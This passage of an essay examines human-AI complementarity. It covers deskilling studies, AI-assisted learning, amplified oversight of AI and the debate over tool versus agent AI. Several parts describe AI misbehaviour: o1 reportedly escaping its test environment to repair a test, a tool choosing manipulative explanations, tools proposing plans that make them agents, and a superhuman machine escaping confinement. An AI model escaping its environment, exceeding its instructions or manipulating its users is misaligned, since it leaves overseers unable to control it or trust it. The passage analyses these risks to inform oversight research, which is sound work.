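In both studies, the model working alone had a complete, well-written description of the case. In a clinic, someone first has to question and examine the patient, so the model's solo score overstates what it could do without people. But the British study also shows that access to a capable machine doesn't automatically amplify the people using it.

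### Whether doctors lose their eye

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer software marks suspicious spots on the screen as she works. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The same 19 doctors carried out both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their career. Their detection rate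 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison can't establish that the software caused the drop. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for this, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the adjustment probably didn't remove all of the difference. She also points out that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who noticed that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 counting the assisted ones. Busier doctors might have missed more. The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

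If the drop is real, it complicates the evidence that the software helps. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors who used such software found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations, compared with 36.7% for doctors who didn't. Budzyń and his co-workers suggest that part of this gap may exist because the doctors working without the software had grown used to it on other days and become worse at finding adenomas unaided. Zhou thinks this is hard to confirm without examining each trial.

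The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors using AI only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They recorded 5,013 examinations and counted how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, it barely changed, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement or loss.

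The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the software, so any habit of relying on it could have faded. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, and so lost little skill by using it. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out harm. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, close to the Polish estimate. Several of the less experienced doctors did only a handful of examinations in the last phase, and trainees should improve over two years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

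### Learning with the answer at hand

A trainee has little skill to lose but may never acquire it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes attended four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat program running GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but drew on material from teachers and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

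During practice, pupils with GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the group without AI, and those with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher, so a school judging by homework would have considered both programs successful. When everyone then worked without AI, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% below the group that had never had it. The GPT Tutor pupils avoided most of that harm, but their large advantage in practice did not carry over to unaided work.

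Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults within 15 minutes. Participants worked on fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions ready. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these, and people who hadn't solved 74%. But the screening excluded people who couldn't do fractions only from the group without AI, because the others could get the answers from it, and this made the gap look too large. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% with AI against 77% without.

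Deskilling is probably the wrong name for this, because adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The participants had missed some practice, and some had lost patience. In the first experiment, people who had used AI also skipped more problems. They skipped more in the second too, though that difference could have been chance. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and participants might have tried harder if something had depended on the result.

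How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems when working without it. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. The few who ignored it solved 89%. People chose their own approach, so those who asked for hints may already have been more determined. But Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups at the start.

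Programmers show the same pattern. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar experiments and cautions that none of them proves a lasting loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, reports that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Here too, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

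Some results are positive. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people without much education did slightly better in a follow-up exercise after working with AI, and highly educated people did no worse. The follow-up came straight after the main task and did not require participants to apply the same skills to a new problem, so they may have remembered parts of the AI's work. An earlier study of mathematics exercises, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly varied the help that 274 people received. Scores rose by 17% for those who read explanations written by ChatGPT and by about 2% for those with no help.

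### Arrangements that preserve skill

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares experiments of this kind and finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. The effect consistently varies with whether the person or the machine did the thinking. That this explains the difference is still a hypothesis, because researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of an assistant in only three of the studies and have never randomly assigned how people divide the work with it. The hypothesis does fit the cases above, where GPT Tutor left pupils to solve the problem and GPT Base let them copy the answer.

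The timing of the help can have the same effect. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong go program to score 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Professionals study with such programs before and after their games but must play without them. The programs are complementary artifacts by Krakauer's test, because their users now play better unaided than they used to.

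When a machine does people's daily work, they need to do some of it themselves to stay in practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often on routine flights, much as Bainbridge had recommended thirty years earlier. But if a hospital switches off its detection software one day a week to keep its doctors in practice, the patients examined that day may lose any benefit the software brings. Bastani's pupils who used GPT Tutor, by contrast, did better on practice problems than those who used GPT Base, so the safer design for a school need not be less useful.

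### Engineering complementarity for oversight

People also supervise AI systems. They rate a model's answers during training, check whether it has lied, and review what an agent plans to do. Because the outputs are getting longer and harder to judge, researchers have proposed "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people check AI. Rishub Jain and colleagues (2026) argued that such help should aim explicitly at complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. They achieved this in a fact-checking task by using the AI's verdict when it was confident and a person's otherwise.

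In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to extend this to more kinds of oversight tasks. They had 416 people answer 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. A committee of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. But they made different mistakes. On 12.7% of all questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so somebody who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. Pairing people with a model also had more potential to improve accuracy than pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini, because the two models tended to fail on the same questions.

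Nobody has found a reliable way to decide whether to believe the human or the AI. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks and methods for choosing between their answers, mostly based on how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two.

Helping the raters made them less useful as a check. In one arrangement, they saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. This was a proportionally larger drop than the reviewer's fall from 60% to 40% in the example above, even though the raters had lost no skill. Their overall accuracy barely changed because they also agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, so a company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the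 problem. On detailed unsafe plans by agents, accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 81.2%.

The comparison is observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the fall. The questions were also ones that models often get wrong, which makes human correction look more valuable than it would be on easy questions. Still, Skitka's students showed the same pattern with their gauges, and here it affects the people who are supposed to keep AI systems under control.

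Shi and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to show people evidence without the model's verdict, which led to more sensible reliance in Jain's experiments. The other is to ask people for their judgement before showing them any advice. Shi and colleagues think that people supervising models more capable than themselves may need help in the form of tests, or smaller questions they can still check. Bainbridge similarly wrote that if a control room operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is less efficient.

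## Enhanced humans compared with artificial minds, from 1993

If people can't keep up with the machines they supervise, one possible remedy is to make the people more intelligent. Vernor Vinge considered this in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay in which he also suggested mixed chess teams. He expected minds of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He had hoped that enhancing people would be a safer way to create such minds than building artificial ones, but he could not conclude that it was.

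### Vinge's withdrawn hope

Vinge used the term IA to include computer networks and closer links between people and computers. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought IA was very likely much easier than AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. To build an artificial mind, engineers would first have to find out what people really are, and then build a machine that is all of that.

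This reasoning has aged badly. Developers built language models by training networks on what people had written, without first finding out what people are, and the networks have since improved far faster than anyone's brain.

Vinge called some of his own suggestions "a little scary on their face" in terms of safety. Enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution had taught humans to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch, which need not share that history, might be much more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

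Giving everyone access to enhancement would help prevent an enhanced elite, but it would not end rivalry, since a whole population of brilliant people could still go to war. But evolution also gave people sympathy, love for their children and a fear of disgrace, and a mind built from scratch would lack those too. It would be more benign than an enhanced human only if its builders knew how to make it that way. Vinge claimed only that such a mind could be more benign, and elsewhere in the essay he named human extinction as another possible outcome.

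Vinge also doubted that human motives would survive enough enhancement. In the best future he could imagine, people would become their own successors, and knowing their roots would temper any injustice. But a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with the person it used to be.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to prevent highly capable AI from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A blog post, *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), reprints part of his discussion of enhancement. He imagines someone who is nervous about AI and would rather scan people into computers, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade them until they are "super-smart". Hans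 Moravec had proposed this approach, called whole brain emulation, in 1988. Yudkowsky wanted to ask whether it was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid growing attached to an option that didn't exist.

His doubts were about engineering. A faithful simulation has to reproduce every quirk of biology that affects how a brain processes information, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself has. Anyone who could run one would already have hardware powerful enough to attempt AI. He also compared upgrading a human mind to enlarging a living bird step by step, without killing it, until it was as big and fast as a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the 747. Still, he was not confident that safe AI would be easier or safer than enhancement. If somebody found a technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter, he wrote, "I may switch jobs".

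Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compared the routes at greater length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work that matters. He expected enhanced people to make superintelligent AI arrive sooner, since they would do all kinds of research faster. But he thought enhancement would probably still help, because much of the danger lies in the transition itself. An earlier transition need not be riskier, and more capable people should handle it better. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again. Foresight therefore matters more, and intelligence improves foresight more than experience does.

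He was warier of emulation. Researchers trying to copy a particular brain might first learn just enough about brains in general to build a crude brain-like AI, which he considered especially dangerous. Even if emulations came first, the world would still face the risks of artificial superintelligence arriving later.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had become an advocate of enhancement. He and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt to developing more capable AI. In an online supplement to the book, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they describe enhancement as the most promising of several things to do during the halt. They want enhanced researchers to work on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intended.

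They think this problem can be solved, but not by today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who believed they knew how to make gold. An AI smart enough to solve the problem would also be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its work. But people a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might learn to notice when they were fooling themselves, and a large group of them might succeed given years or decades.

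The argument is weakest where it assumes that greater intelligence cures self-deception. Isaac Newton was as clever as anyone in his century and spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they want people well beyond Newton, but nobody can test that claim until such people exist.

### Why an enhanced person might be safer

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because even the cleverest have much the same brain and basic social motives as everyone else. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, they add that people can usually follow another person's reasoning and have some chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. They think even an AI trained to sound human would be far harder to understand.

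This argument requires only that enhanced people's faults be familiar ones that others have practice in handling. But every dictator in history was "pre-aligned" in the same sense, and a familiar fault does more damage in someone more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people may reasonably fear enhanced humans seizing power. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Choosing such people would be difficult, because someone who wants power has good reason to appear altruistic during selection. If the method works on embryos, nobody can choose the altruistic ones.

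Biological enhancement is also slow. A company can copy a new AI model onto thousands of computers in a day, but an enhanced child takes two decades to grow up, and her parents, teachers and friends watch her throughout. If the first children turned out cruel or unstable, people would have time to notice before making many more. Norbert Wiener had asked that people's understanding keep pace with what their machines do, and slow enhancement comes much closer to this than AI does.

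An enhanced person would also live among other people and under their laws, so she would have a reputation and a fear of punishment, which Daniel Dennett said artificial agents lack.

An emulation begins with human motives but keeps few of the other safeguards, because someone could copy it, speed it up or restore it from a backup. To show why nobody could confine a superhuman machine, Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. A week for them would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Guards would have the same problem with a fast emulation of a kindly professor. The argument from human nature is therefore fairly strong for a child with somewhat better genes but weak for an emulation.

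### Easier to harm than to help

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think the danger lies in human motives. Their main critic, the bioethicist John Harris, sets out the argument of their 2008 paper in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). A condensed version follows.

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, ever smaller groups become able to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
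3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do such harm.
4. Nobody yet knows how to improve people's morals enough to prevent it.
5. So until somebody does, faster science is in one respect a change for the worse.

A calculation with invented figures shows how a few people can create a large risk. Suppose that 1,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1% a year. Over fifty years, the chance is 39%. If scientific progress raises the number of capable people to 10,000, the annual chance rises to about 9.5%. Each person's chance would then have to fall to about one in a million to bring the annual chance back to 1%. Persson and Savulescu wanted moral enhancement to reach everyone because the total risk can be alarming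 even if almost everybody is harmless.

The calculation leaves out defence. If better science also stopped nine attempts in ten, 10,000 capable people would be no more dangerous than 1,000 had been. Harris thinks cognitive enhancement is people's best means of self-defence, because it would speed up the development of vaccines and antidotes.

Harris also attacks the first step. Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, in which one man killed 32 people, most of them within minutes, and claimed that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris answers with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu reply that almost any driver could plough into a crowd on any day, while most people never get an opportunity like Schuringa's.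 They compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly all the cards stay in place, so removing a single card can bring it down.

Persson and Savulescu are right about how often the opportunities arise. Harris has the stronger argument about totals, because smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century and a ten-year vaccination programme eradicated it. But neither point settles whether enhancement makes the world safer, which depends on whether defence improves faster than attack. It may do so for smallpox but not for an engineered virus.

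Harris read Persson and Savulescu as recommending that cognitive enhancement wait until moral enhancement was ready. He objected that people would die in the meantime from causes that faster science could have prevented, and that moral enhancement would do nothing about asteroids or incompetence. He cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who feared that a global village would have its global village idiots. Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, added that moral enhancement may depend on the faster science that enhanced minds would produce. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argued similarly that the delay would hold up moral enhancement itself.

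Persson and Savulescu accept much of this. They deny having recommended any pause, and say one would be incoherent for the same reason Fenton gives. They ask why people can't pursue cognitive and moral enhancement at the same time. Part of the remaining disagreement is over whether the two kinds can be told apart. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon (2014) hold that anyone who aims to improve a person's thinking must also aim, in part, at certain moral goods. That may be true of improving someone's judgement, but it is harder to believe of improving their memory for chemistry.

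Capable AI could also increase the number of people able to design a pathogen, because a system with that ability could give it to anyone who can use the system, without enhancing them or waiting twenty years for them to grow up. A company can monitor what its customers ask and refuse some requests, whereas nobody can inspect the thoughts of an enhanced biologist. But a company can't monitor or refuse requests once it has published the model for anyone to download.

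### Whether smarter people would bring dangerous AI sooner

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that many objections to enhancement come from a preference for whatever already exists. In 2006 they proposed the reversal test, in which anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad also considers whether lowering it would be good. If lowering it seems bad too, that person has to explain why the present level, which nobody chose, is about the best one.

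Bostrom and Ord added a second version for people who fear the change rather than the result. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is going to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors prevent the loss with a permanent enhancement. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone becomes cleverer than before. Few people would want doctors to undo the enhancement. Bostrom and Ord argued that people who would rather keep it should object less to introducing it now.

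Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, applied the test to AI in 2025. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk that AGI destroys humanity. He thinks it wouldn't, and he finds it implausible that today's level of intelligence is the best one, so he concludes that greater intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He acknowledges that this isn't proof.

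His first answer is disputable, because someone who shares Persson and Savulescu's worries can consistently say that a less intelligent humanity would have built neither hydrogen bombs nor large neural networks. Even if his answer is right, it supports only a small increase in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen wants gains of 30 to 50 IQ points or more, which could be bad even if a small gain would be good.

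His other reasons don't depend on the test. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify a gamble on AGI. Good outcomes also usually require more understanding than bad ones, just as helping a patient through surgery requires more knowledge than cutting her open. Smarter leaders of AI companies might see the danger and stop. Even if they didn't, they might lose heart once many people who were obviously smarter than them told them to stop.

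Benson-Tilsen then made the opposite case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he doesn't believe all of it as stated and says only that some of it gives him pause. He divides AI research into "red" research, which scales up ideas that already work using huge amounts of money and computing power, and "blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Blue research needs little more than a clever person with an ordinary computer, so regulators can hardly detect it, whereas they can find a large data centre. Because blue research depends most on difficult ideas, it would gain most from enhanced minds, so enhancement might speed up the kind of research that governments are least able to control.

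Alignment research might gain less. Many people can work in parallel on making AI more capable, because they can run experiments and see what works. Alignment researchers can't yet study the systems that worry them most, and each has to absorb much of what others have learned before making progress. Regulation might gain least. It depends on legislators, most of whom would have been born too early to benefit, and on how quickly people come to terms with a danger.

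Enhancement might not help even if it sped up alignment research as much as AI development. Suppose that AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both kinds of research, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 20, so AGI would still come first, and ten years sooner than it otherwise would. To avoid this, enhanced researchers need either to strongly favour alignment over AI development or to work while AI development is halted. Yudkowsky and Soares insist on a halt for much the same reason.

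Benson-Tilsen also answers the reversal test by arguing that the present level of intelligence may be special, because today's institutions have adapted to people as they are. Teachers, friends and courts might be worse at noticing when a very unusual person is lying, mistaken or overconfident. Raising IQ without raising wisdom could be like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. This is a reason to go slowly, but not to stay at the present level for ever, since institutions can adapt again if they have time.

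The behavior of very clever people today gives some evidence of how enhanced people would act. One commenter on part 2 assumed his own IQ was 145 and estimated that 11 million people had a higher one, a figure he later cut to several million. He observed that almost none of them were doing anything about the risk from AI, and concluded that intelligence does little for a person's grasp of strategy. This evidence is rough, because it doesn't cover people far above that level, and many of those he counted may have judged the risk to be small. But anyone who expects enhanced people to see the danger and act on it should be able to explain why so few gifted people do so already.

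### How much anyone could gain

Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen hope for enormous gains. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the average, which would be an IQ of about 205. On a normal curve, only about one person in a trillion is that far above average, so the odds are roughly a hundred to one against there being even one in a world of eight billion. IQ tests can't measure that far, and nobody knows what such a person would be like.

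The nearest method to hand is embryo selection. A couple using in vitro fertilisation produces several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a formula predicts from thousands of genetic variants which one would score highest on an intelligence test. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = *i* × *r* × *s*

Here *s* is how much the couple's embryos vary in their genes for IQ, *r* is the correlation between the predicted and the true genetic differences, and *i* is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. IQ has a standard deviation of 15. If genes explain half the variation between people, the genetic part has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.5, or 10.6. About half of that genetic variation is between siblings, so *s* is 10.6 × √0.5, or about 7.5 points.

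For ten embryos, *i* is 1.54, so selecting with a perfect predictor would gain about 11.5 points, the figure that Carl Shulman and Bostrom gave in 2014. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting from ten embryos with real predictors would gain only about 2.5 points, which implies an *r* of about 0.2. Doubling *r* would still yield less than 5 points. More embryos wouldn't help much, because *i* rises only to 2.51 for a hundred. Many couples have fewer than ten, and some embryos fail to implant.

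A gain of 3 or 4 points would be hard to notice in one child and would not create an elite. It also wouldn't produce anyone who could solve a problem that von Neumann could not.

Larger gains would need repeated selection. Laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo, combine them, and select again, completing several generations in a few years with no children born in between. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit at about 65 IQ points for five rounds of choosing the best of ten. That assumes a predictor that is very accurate and stays accurate for combinations of genes that no living person has. Biologists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's analysis guessed that with $200 million to $1 billion and government permission, researchers could develop strong enhancement of this sort within five to ten years.

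Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Some stimulant drugs already improve adults' cognition, but only slightly. A 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues found average improvements of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate in healthy people. A few writers have argued that doctors might one day edit the genes in an adult's brain cells. This would require changing many genes in many cells, and nobody has shown that it would raise intelligence in a fully developed brain.

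Brain implants have progressed mainly as a treatment for paralysis. In 1993 Vinge thought a link of even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims. In 2023 researchers at Stanford turned a paralysed woman's attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal speech. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at about 8 bits a second, slightly slower than a healthy person with a mouse. These are great gains for the patients, but they restore abilities that other people already have.

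Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that a screen already puts information into the brain quite efficiently. To do more, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows what format the brain stores them in. According to *SRG 4*, more notes from the reading group, Bostrom had expected the same obstacle and doubted that one brain could download directly from another, because each represents concepts in its own way.

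Emulation is further off. In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons, and decades later researchers were still trying to build a simulation that behaves like the living animal.

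### Whether there is time

A child from an embryo selected in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and might finish a doctorate at 25, in 2052. If strong enhancement methods first needed five to ten years of development, the first strongly enhanced researchers would start work between about 2057 and 2062. Another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's analysis expected society to insist that one lightly modified generation grow up safely before allowing anything stronger. He put the wait at about fifty years but called this a wild guess.

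Forecasters who expect rapid AI progress think AI will reach that point much earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was roughly a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, when the selected child would be one year old. In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, when the child would be five.

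Forecasts that put AGI later leave more time for human enhancement. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that its panel of experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, said 2047. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' two answers imply about a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050, two years before the child finishes her doctorate. But the institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

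Whether enhanced researchers could arrive first depends heavily on whose forecast is right. If AI progresses even roughly as fast as the fastest forecasts suggest, enhanced researchers could do so only after a decades-long halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and write that enhancement could not save anyone from an AI breakthrough as early as 2028 or 2032. They also reject the idea that enhanced people could keep pace with AI once it was ahead, and compare such people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T.

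A shorter wait would require methods that work on adults, such as implants, or emulation if it ever became possible. But part of the reason for trusting an enhanced child is that she changes slowly and grows up among people who can watch her. Someone whose abilities jumped within a year would still have human motives at the start, but the people around her would have far less time to see how she behaved.

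## Whether assisting systems turn into autonomous ones, from 2012

If enhanced researchers would arrive too late, amplification has to mean ordinary people working with better machines. Licklider expected such partnerships to last only until machines could do the thinking alone. Since 2012, writers on AI safety have debated whether people could prolong these partnerships by building machines that advise and leave the action to a person.

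### A planner that only reports

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Some donors had asked about the Singularity Institute, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute was then called. It was working on the alignment problem for a future superintelligent machine. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the machine's design, because nobody could test it before releasing it. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

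Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The tool then displays that action with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. He observed that in nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. A tool built this way might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. It could also help people design a safe agent and test that agent's goals before letting it act.

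Karnofsky had already answered several objections. Some people thought that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and suggest what else to collect. Others expected teams racing for power to build agents anyway. He answered that such reckless people would ignore the institute's safety theories too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a fair reply to the institute, but in making it he concedes that somebody may prefer to build an agent.

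### Replies to Karnofsky

Yudkowsky replied that displaying the result is harder than it sounds. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, so any explanation short enough to read omits almost everything, and the programmers need a rule for what to keep. If the rule favours explanations that lead to good outcomes, the program may select a false one because it works, and if it favours those that leave the user with accurate beliefs, the program may select predictions that come true because the user reads them. For example, a patient who reads that he will certainly die may refuse treatment and die as a result. The program could cause this without malice, just by searching through the things it could display. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky did not rule out that tools might be somewhat safer than agents, but he denied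 that calling a design a tool made its mathematics much easier to get right.

The blog post *Tools want to become agents* argues that the plans a tool suggests can be dangerous. Suppose a user asks a very capable tool for the best way to reach some goal with her resources, which include the tool itself. The tool may be cleverer than anything else she owns, so for many goals the best plan would be to turn it into an agent that pursues the goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, since the conversion could be a side effect of something complicated. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would stop. The reply was that the plan it suggested before stopping could still create an agent.

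This can't happen with Google Maps, because it can only propose routes. A tool that searches a wider range of plans is more useful but also riskier. A person still has to carry out the plan, and she can refuse if she sees what it would cause. But often she asked for help because she couldn't have thought of the plan herself, and she may not understand it well enough to know she should refuse.

A system administrator in the same discussion of Karnofsky's proposal described a more ordinary route from tool to agent, one that requires no scheming by the program, only an owner who gets tired of clicking "yes". He would write a program to answer a question, and once it answered reliably, he gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible, until it ran in the background without bothering him. He had learned to do this safely through long experience and many errors, and he still got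 surprises.

Language models have made that last step very easy. A model that only produces text is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but if somebody writes a short program that runs the text as commands and feeds the results back to the model, the two together are an agent. The separation between steps that Karnofsky described lets programmers display an action instead of executing it, but it also lets them add execution to a tool.

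Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that training a model to be more effective tends to make it act like an agent, whether or not its engineers want that. They cite OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The example is weaker than it looks, because the testers had given o1 a task and the means to run commands. It shows an agent going beyond its instructions, which is worrying, but not a question-answering system turning into an agent unaided.

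### Why agents might win

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would choose agents over tools because agents are better. Branwen gave one reason from economics and another from how machines learn.

The economic reason to make an assisting system autonomous is that the person eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a job takes an hour, of which a machine needs 50 minutes and a human reviewer 10. If engineers make the machine a hundred times faster, the job takes ten and a half minutes with the reviewer and thirty seconds without her. Her share of the time has risen from a sixth to nearly all of it. This reverses Licklider's situation in 1957, when the machine's share of the work was the part worth speeding up. Gwern applies the point to firms that trade shares within fractions of a second, which would be too slow if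 many people were involved in each trade. In August 2012 faulty software at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Gwern adds that customers mostly want a result rather than advice, as a traveller who asks for directions wants to be at her destination.

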